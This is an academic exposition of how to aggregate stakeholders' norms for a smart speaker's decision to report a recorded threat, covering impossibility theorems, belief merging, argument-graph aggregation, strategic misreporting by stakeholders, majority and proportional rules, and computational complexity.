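Arrow's theorem and the List-Pettit theorem cover any rule that combines agents' rankings or judgments into a group's, whether or not the rule counts ballots. Logical methods, which reason from the content of what agents submit, must therefore also violate at least one of the theorems' conditions, and different families of methods violate different ones.

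Merging by distance violates independence. The sum operator compares whole possible worlds, so its result on *r*, whether the speaker should report the recording, also depends on what the seven agents think about *p* and *q*. Using maximal consistent subsets instead fails to guarantee a definite outcome, and it left the seven agents with no answer to any of the three questions.

Methods that rank agents or norms do not treat them equally. The lexicographic rule satisfies independence, but its highest-ranked agent is a dictator. If some norms have equal rank, there may also be no definite outcome.

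The condition that the Jiminy advisor violates depends on the level. Up to level 3, the advisor ranks no stakeholder above another, but it may return several rival sets of duties. It also violates independence, because whether the argument for reporting is accepted depends on arguments about other duties. Level 4 produced a single outcome for the speaker by ranking the stakeholders.

A search for norms that everyone could accept may find none. Nash bargaining can still pick an arrangement, but it violates independence. In the earlier example, the chosen arrangement changed from the compromise to never reporting once the user could buy a rival speaker, although nobody's ranking of those two arrangements had changed.

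### An impossibility theorem for merging

The standard merging framework cannot represent a dictator, because a profile lists the submissions without recording who made them. Mata Díaz and Pino Pérez (2016), in *Impossibility in Belief Merging*, therefore attach each submission to an agent. They also let agents submit more than a formula, such as a ranking of all possible worlds. The top worlds in the ranking represent the agent's beliefs or goals.

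They keep the postulates that the result satisfies the constraint, doesn't depend on how one words the constraint, and changes in an orderly way when the constraint becomes stricter. They then add three conditions modelled on Arrow's. In terms of worlds, these are:

- **Standard domain.** For any three worlds, an agent can submit any ranking of them, including one with ties.
- **Pareto condition.** If every agent ranks one world above another, so does the group.
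- **Independence.** The group's ranking of two worlds depends only on how the agents rank those two.

If there are at least two propositions, every operator that meets all three conditions is dictatorial, meaning that each group has one agent whose strict preferences always become the group's. The other agents can affect the result only where the dictator is indifferent, as under the lexicographic rule. The Pareto condition follows from IC5 and IC6, so the usual operators satisfy it and must fail one of the other two.

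Merging plain formulas fails the standard domain condition, at least when there are only two propositions. Two propositions give four worlds. Any three of these worlds can be ranked with a single favourite in nine ways, six without ties and three in which the other two worlds tie. All worlds that satisfy an agent's formula share the top place, so a formula can represent one of these rankings only if at most one of the three worlds satisfies it. Only seven consistent formulas meet this requirement, so at least two of the nine rankings have no corresponding formula.

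This is a poor way to escape the theorem, because it works by stopping agents from expressing what they want. No formula could express how four of the 23 voters ranked the household, the police and silence.

When agents submit full rankings, the sum operator meets standard domain and the Pareto condition but fails independence. The operator gives each world points for its place in each agent's ranking and adds them up. Without ties, this is the Borda count. Among the 23 voters, silence won with 25 points against 24 for the police. If two of the nine voters who ranked the police first, silence second and the household last swap their last two options, silence drops to 23 points and the police win, even though no voter has changed how they rank the police against silence.

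Failing independence makes it possible for an operator to have no dictator but doesn't guarantee it. Mata Díaz and Pino Pérez describe an operator that follows one agent's ranking and uses the sum of everyone's rankings only to break ties. It fails independence and is still dictatorial.

### Combining graphs of arguments

A designer entered by hand which of the speaker's duties conflict. Stakeholders may well dispute this coding, which determined whether the speaker reported the planned killings. *Preservation of Semantic Properties during the Aggregation of Abstract Argumentation Frameworks* (Chen and Endriss, 2017) studies a group whose members consider the same arguments but disagree about which arguments defeat which others. Each member submits a graph of these defeats, and a rule combines the graphs into one.

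The obvious rule accepts a defeat if a majority does. Suppose there are three arguments, one for alerting the household, one for calling the police and one for staying silent:

| Stakeholder | Defeats | Accepted argument |
|---|---|---|
| User | household → police, household → silence, police → silence | household |
| Law | police → silence, police → household, silence → household | police |
| Manufacturer | silence → household, silence → police, household → police | silence |
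| Majority | household → police, police → silence, silence → household | none |

Although each stakeholder's graph has no cycles and supports one action, the majority's graph is a cycle and supports no action, so Condorcet's problem recurs.

Chen and Endriss ask which rules preserve a property that all the agents' graphs share. They mostly consider rules that decide each defeat separately and apply the same test to every defeat. One of these, the nomination rule, accepts a defeat as soon as one agent does. Provided there are enough arguments, they find:

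| Property shared by all the agents' graphs | Rules that preserve it |
|---|---|
| No members of a given set defeat each other | Every rule that never adds a defeat nobody submitted |
| A given set is admissible | The nomination rule, but no rule that requires two or more supporters |
| A given set is a stable extension | The nomination rule, among others they leave open |
| The graph has no cycles | Only rules that give some agent a veto |
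| The grounded extension isn't empty | Only rules that give some agent a veto |
| A given argument is acceptable | Only dictatorships |
| A given set is the grounded extension | Only dictatorships |
| Every preferred extension is stable | Only dictatorships |

The results about dictatorships also assume that the rule accepts every unanimous defeat and adds none of its own.

When there are at least as many arguments as agents, preventing cycles requires an agent with a veto, who can keep any defeat out of the group's graph. If no agent belongs to every coalition that can get a defeat accepted, the defeats in a cycle can be assigned to such coalitions so that the group accepts the whole cycle but no agent does. The three stakeholders above produced a cycle this way by majority.

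The result about acceptable arguments is more troubling, because agents may care more about which arguments the group accepts than about the arrows. Suppose all three stakeholders agree that the voices on the recording could have come from a film, and that this would defeat the argument for reporting. One rejects the film theory because of the television's log, another because of the cinema listings, and the third because of what a neighbour said, so all three accept the argument for reporting. But each reply to the film theory has only one supporter. Under majority rule, the group therefore drops all three replies and rejects the argument for reporting.

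The nomination rule would keep all the replies, but it fails in another case. The user holds that the log defeats the film theory, which defeats the argument for reporting. The manufacturer agrees that the log counts against the film theory but thinks that audible theme music discredits the log. The manufacturer also thinks the speaker should report possible threats even if they may come from a film, so it sees nothing that defeats the argument for reporting. Both therefore accept that argument. But when the nomination rule combines their arrows, the music defeats the log, so the film theory stands and defeats the argument for reporting.

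These examples contain the two patterns that force a dictatorship in the general theorem of *Graph Aggregation* (Endriss and Grandi, 2016). In the first, the group must accept at least one of several arrows to keep the property. In the second, accepting two arrows forces it to accept a third, since the argument for reporting would survive if the music defeated the film theory as well as the log. Arrow's theorem is a special case because rankings have both patterns. Completeness requires *x* to be at least as good as *y* or the reverse, and transitivity derives a third comparison from two others.

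Rules that don't decide each arrow separately avoid these results. Chen and Endriss point to rules that pick a graph as close as possible to the submitted ones. A designer can restrict these rules to graphs with the desired property. Merging avoids such results in the same way.

If disagreements about defeats come only from different rankings of values, the agents share the same attacks and differ only on which ones succeed. If there are two values, such as safety and privacy, and an odd number of agents who each rank one above the other, majority rule gives the group the same graph as the larger side. The group's graph therefore keeps every property that all the agents' graphs share. The impossibility theorems don't apply because the value rankings limit which graphs the agents can submit.

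This protection disappears with three values. Suppose that the arguments for the household, the police and silence all attack each other, and each promotes a different value. Three rankings of these values then produce the three graphs in the first table, and the majority vote gives a cycle that matches no ranking. The group could instead combine the rankings first and derive the graph from the result, but then Arrow's theorem applies to the rankings.

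### Modal judgments and obligations

In *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments*, Nagai and Ono (2026) prove an impossibility theorem for judgments about what must or may be the case, although such judgments might seem too loosely connected for one. In their main case, the agents judge formulas with one proposition *p* and a repeated necessity operator □, where □□*p* means "it is necessary that it is necessary that *p*".

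The connections come from the arrangement of the possible worlds. In one of the smallest arrangements the theorem covers, four worlds form a circle and each leads to the next. A starting world outside the circle leads to worlds 1 and 2. A formula □*p* is true at a world if *p* is true in all the worlds it leads to. At the starting world, this gives:

- □*p*: *p* is true in worlds 1 and 2.
- □□*p*: *p* is true in worlds 2 and 3.
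- □□□*p*: *p* is true in worlds 3 and 4.
- □□□□*p*: *p* is true in worlds 4 and 1.

Anyone who accepts the first and third formulas has to accept the other two. Suppose one agent thinks *p* is true only in worlds 1 and 2, another only in worlds 3 and 4, and a third in all four. Majorities accept □*p* and □□□*p*, but only one agent accepts □□*p*, so the majority judgments are inconsistent. Nagai and Ono prove that a rule for such formulas has to be a dictatorship if it always gives consistent and complete judgments, respects unanimity, and treats accepting a formula and accepting its negation alike. This last condition implies independence. They also describe procedures without a dictator, such as majority voting in a fixed order, which do not satisfy independence.

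Standard deontic logic uses the same semantics for obligation, with □ read as "it is obligatory that". Axiom D holds in the example because every world leads to at least one world, so the theorem formally covers the judgments "*p* is obligatory", "it is obligatory that *p* is obligatory", and so on. But it implies little about the speaker's stakeholders, who don't submit such nested obligations. The agents in the theorem also agree on which worlds lead to which and disagree only about where *p* is true. For obligations, this would mean that they disagree only about the facts, whereas stakeholders who argue about a private threat often agree on the facts and disagree about what is acceptable.

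The List-Pettit theorem applies more directly to ordinary obligations. In standard deontic logic, someone ought to both report a threat and alert the household exactly when they ought to do each, so judgments on these three obligations have the same structure as judgments on *p*, *q* and "*p* and *q*". If the agents instead choose which conditional norms to adopt, and any set of norms is allowed, the norms have no such connections and the group can decide each one separately. The conflict then appears when the speaker detaches its obligations.

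### Misreporting to a merging operator

Giving up independence has a cost. Dietrich and List's result on manipulation implies that if a judgment aggregation rule lacks independence, an agent can sometimes gain by lying, and many logical methods lack it. For merging, one first has to define what counts as a gain. An agent submits a formula, which separates acceptable worlds from unacceptable ones, and the result is also a set of worlds. Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis (2011), in *The Strategy-Proofness Landscape of Merging*, use three main measures of how satisfied the agent is with the result:

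- **Weak:** the agent is satisfied if at least one world in the result is acceptable.
- **Strong:** the agent is satisfied only if every world in the result is acceptable.
- **Share:** satisfaction is the proportion of worlds in the result that are acceptable.

An operator is strategy-proof for a given satisfaction measure if no agent can increase its satisfaction by misreporting, even if it knows what everyone else submits.

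In their main example, Marie, Alain and Pierre are planning a holiday. Marie would accept a long holiday at both the seaside and the mountains, a short one in the mountains, or a short one at home. Alain would accept a long holiday at the seaside or a short one in the mountains. Pierre would accept a long holiday at the seaside or a short one at home. The friends add up Hamming distances. The other four combinations are never close to winning, so the table leaves them out:

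| Holiday | Marie, honest | Marie, lying | Alain | Pierre | Total, honest | Total, lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, home | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Short, mountains | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long, seaside | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Long, both | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

If Marie is honest, three holidays tie, including the long one at the seaside, which she doesn't want. If she hides that she would accept a long holiday at both places, only the two short holidays remain, and she likes both. Her satisfaction rises from 0 to 1 on the strong measure and from two thirds to 1 on the share measure. She was already satisfied on the weak measure. Honesty hurts her because the long seaside holiday differs in only one respect from one she would accept.

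How well an operator resists such lies depends on the distance, the measure and the circumstances:

| Operator | Weak measure | Strong measure | Share measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drastic distance | always resists | always resists | always resists |
| Sum of Hamming distances | only if the liar accepts a single world, or there are two agents and no constraint | same as weak | only if the liar accepts a single world |
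| Leximax with Hamming distances | can fail even in the simplest cases | only with two agents, no constraint and a liar who accepts a single world | can fail even in the simplest cases |
| Maximal consistent subsets | always resists | always resists | can fail even in the simplest cases |

The drastic distance only distinguishes agreement from disagreement, so agents can't manipulate the result by exaggerating how much they disagree. Leximax is more vulnerable because it favors results close to every agent, which lets one agent pull the result by reporting a more distant position. Everaere and colleagues conclude that arbitration operators are generally more sensitive to manipulation than majority operators.

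An agent can also raise its score on the share measure by splitting its wishes into shorter sentences. If the user submits "alert the household and call the police" as one sentence and the manufacturer submits "don't call the police", the maximal consistent subsets leave three worlds, one of which the user accepts. If the user submits the two parts as separate sentences, only two worlds remain, so the user's share rises from a third to a half. The weak and strong measures do not change.

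All three measures assume that an agent cares about its whole position. Each of the seven agents accepts a single world, so by the table none of them can gain under the sum operator. But suppose one of the two agents who accept *q* and reject *p* only wants to prevent the report. If it submits (no, no, no), the total distance of reporting rises from 8 to 9 and that of (yes, no, no) falls from 10 to 9. The two worlds tie, and the speaker no longer has to report. The agent's own world is in neither result, so this doesn't count as a gain on any of the measures. The agent can also achieve this under the drastic distance by submitting (yes, no, no), which then has three supporters, as many as reporting.

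This is ordinary tactical voting. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that if at least three options can win, any rule that picks a single winner from complete rankings is manipulable or dictatorial. The positive results for merging depend on treating all acceptable worlds as equally good and all others as equally bad. Everaere and colleagues also test a fourth measure, which counts how many propositions separate the result from the agent's true position. None of the operators they test is strategy-proof under this measure, even with two agents who each accept a single world.

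They find that, under any distance-based operator, an agent never gains on the first three measures just by pretending to accept more worlds than it does. With the sum operator, an agent who can gain on the weak or strong measure can always do so by reporting only one of the worlds it accepts. Such a liar has to hide worlds it would accept, so Alain and Pierre could catch Marie if they knew she would enjoy a long holiday at both places.

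Under a lexicographic rule for complete rankings, nobody gains by lying, but this is because the top agent is a dictator. The top agent gets one of its best options, and the next agent chooses only among the options that the top agent ranks joint best. In Nash bargaining, the user can gain by inventing a rival speaker that would be worth 3, because the option of never reporting then wins.

### Gaming an argument-based advisor

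With the Jiminy advisor, a stakeholder can gain by changing the form of its norms, without hiding any of them, because permissions override obligations in the advisor's model. For example, the manufacturer's norm requires the speaker to collect data without permission when it finds a threat. The manufacturer could gain by rewriting this obligation as a permission, so that the speaker *may* collect the data.

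The new norm only permits data collection, but its argument is stronger. When Collect was an obligation, it defeated the duty to comply with the law, while it and the duty of privacy defeated each other. As a permission, it defeats both duties and neither can defeat it. Level 2 then has a single preferred extension, in which the speaker must report the threat, may collect data without permission, and has no duty to protect privacy or comply with the law. If the stakeholders have agreed to stop at the first level without a dilemma, the manufacturer succeeds. It may not need a norm that requires the speaker to collect data, because it programs the speaker's usual behaviour.

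Moving to the higher levels doesn't help. At level 3, the permission also defeats the duty to comply with the GDPR. At level 4, the law takes priority over the manufacturer, but Liao and colleagues define such rankings so that they only reorder arguments of the same kind, so a permission from the manufacturer still defeats an obligation from the law.

Bulygin's point was that a lower authority can't take away a permission granted by a higher one. A designer could therefore let a permission override only obligations from the same source or a lower one. But this requires ranking the stakeholders from the start, which the first three levels were meant to avoid.

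Constitutive norms offer another way to manipulate the outcome, because they can determine which ranking applies. In the speaker's case, the rankings depend on brute facts, such as whether the speaker has found a threat. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification, since whether something counts as a threat is an institutional fact that people can dispute. Suppose the advisor has the norm "if a recording counts as a product test, the manufacturer takes priority over the user". The manufacturer can then gain priority by adding a constitutive norm that any recording made at home counts as a product test.

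Suppose also that the user has a constitutive norm by which recordings made at home count as private life, and that the argument from this norm defeats the manufacturer's argument and is not defeated by it. Without a safeguard, the manufacturer could still succeed by circular reasoning. Assuming that the recording is a product test gives the manufacturer priority, which makes its argument stronger than the user's, so the assumption survives the user's objection.

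Liao and colleagues block this with a separate check on a smaller graph, which contains only the facts, the arguments from constitutive norms and the arguments for rankings, without obligations or permissions. Rankings have no effect in this graph. The advisor accepts a set of arguments at level 4 only if the part of the set that belongs to the smaller graph is an extension of the smaller graph. The user's argument defeats the manufacturer's there, so the argument for the ranking fails and the manufacturer gets no priority.

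The guard is only partial, because the smaller graph still contains the constitutive norms. If the user hasn't said what a recording at home counts as, nothing defeats the manufacturer's definition and the ranking takes effect. The ranking can also take effect if the two definitions defeat each other, as "this is a product test" and "this is not a product test" would. The smaller graph then has two preferred extensions, one of which contains the manufacturer's definition and the ranking it triggers. This leaves the advisor with two candidates, although the user might have expected to win. Checking with the grounded extension would be stricter, since it would accept neither definition and so trigger no ranking.

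The stakeholders' norms are public in this model, so a user who notices the manufacturer's definition can submit an opposing one. But to notice it, the user has to read the definitions carefully enough to see which rankings they trigger, and a manufacturer with a legal department is more likely to do this than a family.

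## Should the number of supporters count?

Suppose four agents submit the norm "if there is a threat, do not report it" and a fifth submits "if there is a threat, report it". The speaker has recorded a threat, so it has to break one of the two norms.

### Four agents against one

A majority vote forbids the report by four to one. Merging by the sum of distances also forbids it, once the constraint includes the threat. Silence breaks one agent's norm and a report breaks four, so their total distances are 1 and 4. If merging compares only the largest distance, the two outcomes tie at 1. Leximax breaks this tie in favour of silence, because fewer agents are at distance 1.

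In an argument graph without priorities, the argument for reporting and each of the four arguments against it defeat each other. This gives two preferred extensions, one containing the argument for reporting and the other containing the four against it. There would still be two extensions with 400 agents against one, because a single argument can defeat any number of others. If the agents are ranked, the speaker follows the highest-ranked agent.

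One can test whether a method counts supporters by letting three of the four agents change sides:

| Method | Four against reporting, one for | One against reporting, four for |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | silence | report |
| Merging by sum | silence | report |
| Merging by leximax | silence | report |
| Merging by largest distance | tie | tie |
| Maximal consistent subsets | no answer | no answer |
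| Argument graph without priorities | two rival extensions | two rival extensions |
| Ranking with the fifth agent on top | report | report |

Searching for norms that everyone could accept would mean looking for a third option, such as alerting the household first. The number of supporters may still matter in choosing between compromises. Suppose one compromise gives four agents a gain of 3 each and the fifth a gain of 2, for a Nash product of 162. If another gives the four only 2 each, the fifth would have to gain more than 10 for that compromise to win. Scanlon's test, by contrast, compares objections one person at a time, so four mild complaints don't add up to a serious one.

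The fifth agent can do much better by submitting a permission to report instead of an obligation. Permissions override obligations in the 2023 model of Liao and colleagues, so this one argument defeats the other four and none of them defeats it. The speaker may then report the threat, and the result would be the same with 400 opposing agents. In their 2018 paper, Liao and colleagues mention that an agreement could also depend on the number and importance of the stakeholders, but they leave this to future work.

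### Equal standing and eccentric norms

In the argument graph, three of the four agents could have submitted nothing without changing the result. This seems unfair to them, although the method is anonymous. A stronger form of equal standing requires that each additional supporter can affect the result. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, with two options, majority rule is the only rule that treats the agents alike, treats the options alike, and lets one agent break a tie by changing sides.

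Counting also protects a group against a single eccentric norm. Without counting, if one agent out of 401 submits a permission to publish private conversations, that permission cancels the duty of privacy that the other 400 submitted. A majority vote would reject the permission.

A designer could keep the argument graph and admit only norms or objections with enough supporters. But such a quota can remove good replies as well as eccentric norms, as it did when three stakeholders each had a different reply to the film theory. Lauren, Belardinelli and Toni (2021) prove in *Aggregating Bipolar Opinions (With Appendix)* that in graphs where arguments also support each other, any quota above one supporter can cause the same problem when there are four or more assumptions.

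### The Condorcet jury theorem

The number of supporters can also be evidence that a view is right. Condorcet proved that if each member of a group is more likely to be right than wrong on a yes/no question, and they judge independently, a majority is more likely to be right than any one member. The probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the group grows.

Suppose five people listen to the recording and each independently has a 60% chance of judging correctly whether it contains a threat. The chance is 34.6% that exactly three are right, 25.9% that four are, and 7.8% that all five are, so the majority is right about 68% of the time. With 101 listeners, this rises to about 98%.

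The theorem also suggests how much to trust a four-to-one split. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, each listener who favours an answer multiplies its odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each who rejects it divides them by 1.5. The odds that the four are right are therefore 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1, a probability of 77%. If the listeners split 400 to 1, the majority would be practically certain to be right.

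But the conditions are strict:

- There must be a correct answer. This is plausible for whether the voices came from a film, and much less so for whether threats ought to be reported. Some defenders of the theorem apply it to policy anyway, on the view that voters judge which policy best serves the public good.
- Each listener must be more likely to be right than wrong. If each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of five is right 32% of the time and a majority of 101 about 2%.
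- The judgments must be independent. If the recording is misleading, everyone who hears it may make the same mistake.

One can relax the last condition a little. Suppose each listener has a 60% chance of being right when judging alone, but sometimes copies an equally reliable leader. If listeners copy less than one time in six, the majority of a very large group is still almost certainly right. If they copy more often, most of them will be wrong whenever the leader is, so the majority's reliability falls to the leader's 60%.

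### Why four supporters may not be enough

People usually think that some claims shouldn't depend on a vote. If four members of a household want to publish the fifth member's private conversations, their number doesn't give them permission. Similarly, four people who want to avoid a visit by the police shouldn't outvote the potential victim of a threat, who would lose far more if nobody reported it. Sum-based merging can't represent this difference in losses when each agent's norm is either kept or broken, because every broken norm adds 1 to the total.

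Expertise can outweigh numbers even on questions of fact. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush showed that the most reliable way to combine independent judgments is to weight each person by log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is their chance of being right. A specialist who is right 90% of the time has a weight of log 9. Five listeners who are each right 60% of the time have a combined weight of about log 7.6, and six have about log 11.4, so the group should follow the specialist against five of them but not against six. The number of supporters still matters under this rule, but somebody has to know how reliable each person is to apply it.

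Four identical norms may also have a single origin. If four users never changed the manufacturer's default setting, the profile contains four copies of the manufacturer's view. Copies are hard to detect from the norms alone, since people who reach the same conclusion independently would submit the same norm. Asking users for their reasons may help.

The most serious difficulty is deciding who counts as an agent. Suppose the four opponents of reporting are members of one family and the fifth agent is the legislature. The vote is a tie if the family counts as one stakeholder, and the family loses if the legislature counts as the millions of people it represents. A manufacturer could register several subsidiaries and have each submit the same norm. Whoever divides the stakeholders into agents can therefore decide the outcome of a majority vote or a sum-based merger before anyone submits a norm.

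Methods that don't count supporters are unaffected when one agent is split into ten identical agents, because the split changes neither the largest distance nor the number of rival extensions. A method can't have this protection and also let each additional supporter matter unless it can distinguish real supporters from duplicates. A group could fix the list of stakeholders in advance and give each category, such as users or manufacturers, a fixed weight, but it would have to agree on the categories and weights.

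### Proportional merging

The sum operator can give a minority nothing, while leximax can give a small minority as much as a large majority. Haret, Lackner and colleagues (2020), in *Proportional Belief Merging*, look for something in between. In their main example, three agents want the same four items and a fourth agent wants four others. Exactly four of the eight can be chosen. Suppose that the items are house rules for the speaker:

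| Rules from the three / from the one | Sum of distances | Largest distance | Proportional score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 / 0 | 8 | 8 | 6.25 |
| 3 / 1 | 12 | 6 | 6.5 |
| 2 / 2 | 16 | 4 | 6 |
| 1 / 3 | 20 | 6 | 4.83 |
| 0 / 4 | 24 | 8 | 2.08 |

The sum operator gives the three agents all four rules, and leximax gives each side two. The last column comes from proportional approval voting (PAV), a method that Thorvald Thiele proposed in 1895 for electing committees. An agent's first satisfied wish is worth 1 point, the second 1/2, the third 1/3, and so on. A fourth rule for the majority adds 3 × 1/4 = 0.75 points, less than the 1 point added by a first rule for the minority. The best outcome therefore has three rules from the majority and one from the minority, in proportion to the number of agents on each side.

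A proportional rule can still leave out a norm that has very few supporters. *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* (Lackner and Skowron, 2022) describes 100 voters electing a committee of three, where 66 approve *a*, *b* and *c*, 33 approve *d*, and one approves *e*. Under Proportional Approval Voting (PAV), the committee *a*, *b*, *d* scores 132, against 121 for *a*, *b*, *c* and 100 for *a*, *d*, *e*, so the 33 voters get a member but the single voter doesn't.

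A fair share is harder to define when agents also care about which rules the group rejects. Suppose three agents want the same six rules, a fourth wants two others, and the group adopts four of the eight. If only adopted rules count, the fourth agent should get one of the four. If agreement about rejected rules counts equally, each side should agree with the group on a share of the eight decisions that matches its size, which is two decisions for the fourth agent. Adopting four of the majority's rules achieves this, because the fourth agent also opposed the majority's other two, but it gets none of its own rules. Haret and colleagues prove that no merging operator that always gives a consistent result can satisfy both ideas of proportionality.

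The direct extension of PAV gives points only for what an outcome and an agent's wishes have in common, so an agent who wants something not to happen gains nothing from its absence. Applied to the five agents, it makes the speaker report the threat, because the fifth agent gains from a report and the other four are equally satisfied either way. The result would be the same with 400 agents in place of the four. Even with a single agent, who wants the household alerted but not the police, the rule could choose an outcome in which the speaker alerts both. This breaks IC2, which requires the group to adopt exactly what everyone agrees on.

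Haret and colleagues also propose an operator that gives the same diminishing points for agreement on positive and negative items. It satisfies all nine merging postulates and forbids the report in the five-agent case. But no operator can divide a single yes/no decision proportionally. A speaker that reported one threat in five would give the fifth agent a share, but it would break someone's norm every time.

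### Argument graphs with votes

Votes can also help to choose between rival extensions. Bernreiter, Maly and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Voting and Abstract Argumentation to Understand Online Discussions*, let people approve any arguments they find convincing, even conflicting ones. The method computes the preferred extensions from the graph alone, then measures what share of each voter's approved arguments each extension contains. Several rules can turn these shares into a choice:

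- The utilitarian rule picks the extension with the largest total.
- The egalitarian rule makes the worst-represented voter's share as large as possible.
- The harmonic rule sorts the voters from worst to best represented and weights their shares by 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on.
- The coverage rule picks the extension that fully represents the most voters.

Bernreiter and colleagues give an example with four voters and three extensions:

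| Extension | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | utilitarian, coverage |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | harmonic |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | egalitarian |

For the five agents, every rule except the egalitarian one picks the extension against reporting. The egalitarian rule produces a tie because each extension leaves at least one agent with a share of 0. If the fifth agent submits a permission, however, the graph has only one extension, so the votes have no effect.

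Other models let votes affect the defeats themselves. In social argumentation frameworks, as Bernreiter and colleagues describe them, an argument's strength depends on its support and on the support for the arguments that attack it. Four hundred opponents could then weaken the permission. But popularity could protect a bad argument against a good reply that few people have read.

The method can also pick several extensions to show the range of opinion. Bernreiter and colleagues applied it to eight comments from a Canadian online discussion about election reform, adding the attacks between them by hand. The graph had eight preferred extensions, from which each rule chose two. The utilitarian choice gave voters an average representation of 93.8% but left at least one voter with no representation. The egalitarian and harmonic rules gave every voter at least 50%, with an average only 0.2 percentage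 points lower.

However, it isn't always possible to represent every large group. Suppose four voters choose two of three extensions. The first voter is fully represented by any of them, and each of the other three by a different one. Any choice leaves out one of those three voters. That voter and the first make up half the electorate, and the extension that wasn't chosen would have fully represented them both.

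### Opinions on linked statements

People in a debate may disagree about whether, and how strongly, one claim bears on another. *A model to support collective reasoning* (Ganzer, Criado and colleagues, 2020) therefore lets participants rate numerically both how desirable a statement is and how far they accept the reasoning that links one statement to another.

Their example is a proposal to build a sports centre, linked to the statement that the centre would destroy the neighbourhood's character. A mother whose family plays sports strongly supports the proposal, doesn't care much about the neighbourhood's character and largely doubts the link. A retired man opposes the proposal, values the neighbourhood's character and fully accepts the link. A student also opposes the proposal and accepts the link, but is neutral about the neighbourhood's character. A vote on the proposal would treat the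 two opponents alike, although only one of them values the neighbourhood's character.

The participants' values for the proposal are their direct opinions. Their values for related statements and links give indirect opinions about it, and the group can combine either kind or both. Ganzer and colleagues call an opinion coherent if its direct and indirect parts are close enough. They prove that the collective opinion can be coherent even if some participants' opinions are incoherent and the participants disagree about the links.

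Separating the agents' beliefs from their desires could show the speaker where the number of supporters is evidence. Suppose the four agents oppose reporting because they believe it would cause many false alarms. Their agreement that it would is evidence if they judged this independently, but their shared dislike of false alarms shows only what they want. The model combines opinions about desirability but doesn't by itself determine which duties or rights should override them.

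### How people judge the rules

In *Experimental Assessment of Aggregation Principles in Argumentation-Enabled Collective Intelligence*, Awad, Bonnefon and colleagues (2017) asked people which group decisions they find appropriate, comparing two principles. Under the plurality principle, the group adopts the most common verdict on an argument. Under the compatibility principle, the group never accepts an argument that a member rejects, or rejects one that a member accepts. If four agents reject the argument for reporting and one accepts it, the group rejects it under plurality and remains undecided under compatibility.

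The plurality principle can produce inconsistent verdicts on connected arguments, though *Judgment Aggregation in Multi-Agent Argumentation* (2014) identifies kinds of graphs for which this can't happen. The compatibility principle lets one member block a decision, but its proponents argue that it leads to results every member can defend in public.

In the experiment, 400 participants in the United States each read six stories about a committee of ten. In one story, a virologist warns of a flu pandemic, which would be a reason for the government to buy medicines. Journalists say the virologist has a financial interest in the manufacturers, and the virologist's employer denies it. Six committee members believe the employer and four believe the journalists. Participants chose whether the committee should declare itself undecided, which would postpone the decision, or conclude that the government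 should buy the medicines.

Awad and colleagues randomly assigned participants to votes of 6 to 4 or 9 to 1. They also varied whether participants were reminded of the consequences, every member in the story was expected to defend the decision, or all members shared responsibility for a mistake. Three of each participant's six stories involved harm to an individual, such as banning a football player for three games.

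Overall, 64% of answers followed plurality. Plurality had a significant advantage in 11 of the 16 conditions, and compatibility in none. Support for plurality was 68% without personal harm and 59% with it. It was 58% for the 6-to-4 votes. Awad and colleagues report 64% for the 9-to-1 votes, but if the two groups were of similar size, this figure would have to be about 70% to produce the overall average. Telling participants that all members would have to defend the decision or share the blame made no significant difference, which counts against the usual argument for compatibility.

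These results mainly support counting supporters when the disagreement is about facts. The committee in the flu story disagrees about whether an expert has a financial interest, so participants may have followed the majority because it was more likely to be right. They might judge differently if four members had a norm against buying medicines and the fifth had one requiring it. The committee could also postpone its decision, whereas postponing a report about planned killings may amount to deciding against it. The effect of personal harm may be more relevant to norms, since a report to the police can harm the person it names. When a decision would harm someone and the vote was 6 to 4, participants had no clear preference between following the majority and leaving the matter undecided.

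## Can the reasoning be computed and built into machines?

A smart speaker that records a threat has little time to work out what its stakeholders' norms require. Whether a method is practical depends partly on how fast the computation grows as people add norms and arguments. Complexity theory classifies problems by this growth in the worst case, so small or simply structured instances of a hard problem may still be easy to solve.

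### The cost of each step

Four classes of problem matter most here:

- P: A computer can solve the problem in a time that grows at most like a fixed power of the size of the input.
- NP: A computer can check a proposed solution that quickly, but finding one may take a long search.
- Θ₂ᵖ: A computer could solve the problem quickly if it could put a few questions to a device that answers any NP problem instantly. The number of questions grows only like the logarithm of the size of the input.
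- Π₂ᵖ: Nobody knows a quick method for the hardest of these problems even with such a device.

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and one can quickly translate every other problem in the class into it. No known method solves NP-complete problems quickly in every case.

Deriving conclusions from norms usually takes little computation. A program goes through the norms, adds the conclusion of every norm whose condition holds, and repeats this until nothing new appears. With 1,000 norms this takes at most about 1,000 rounds, so the problem is in P. Reasoning by cases, which Liao and colleagues exclude, would require full classical logic, where checking whether a conclusion follows is about as hard as an NP-complete problem. Listing every argument can also take a very long time. If each of 20 steps in a chain can rest on either of two norms, there are 2²⁰ (more than a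 million) arguments for the same conclusion. Alcaraz advises against long chains of constitutive norms, mainly because they make the arguments harder to design.

The difficulty of computing an extension depends on its definition. The grounded extension can be computed in polynomial time, and Alcaraz computed it for a graph of 2,000 arguments and 13,000 arrows in 6 milliseconds on average. But it is NP-complete to decide whether some preferred extension contains a given argument, and Π₂ᵖ-complete to decide whether all of them do. A graph made up of twenty separate pairs of arguments that defeat each other has over a million preferred extensions, while its grounded extension is empty. The grounded extension is easier to compute partly because it leaves such dilemmas open. If a finite graph has no cycles, all the definitions give the same extension, so computing the grounded extension is enough.

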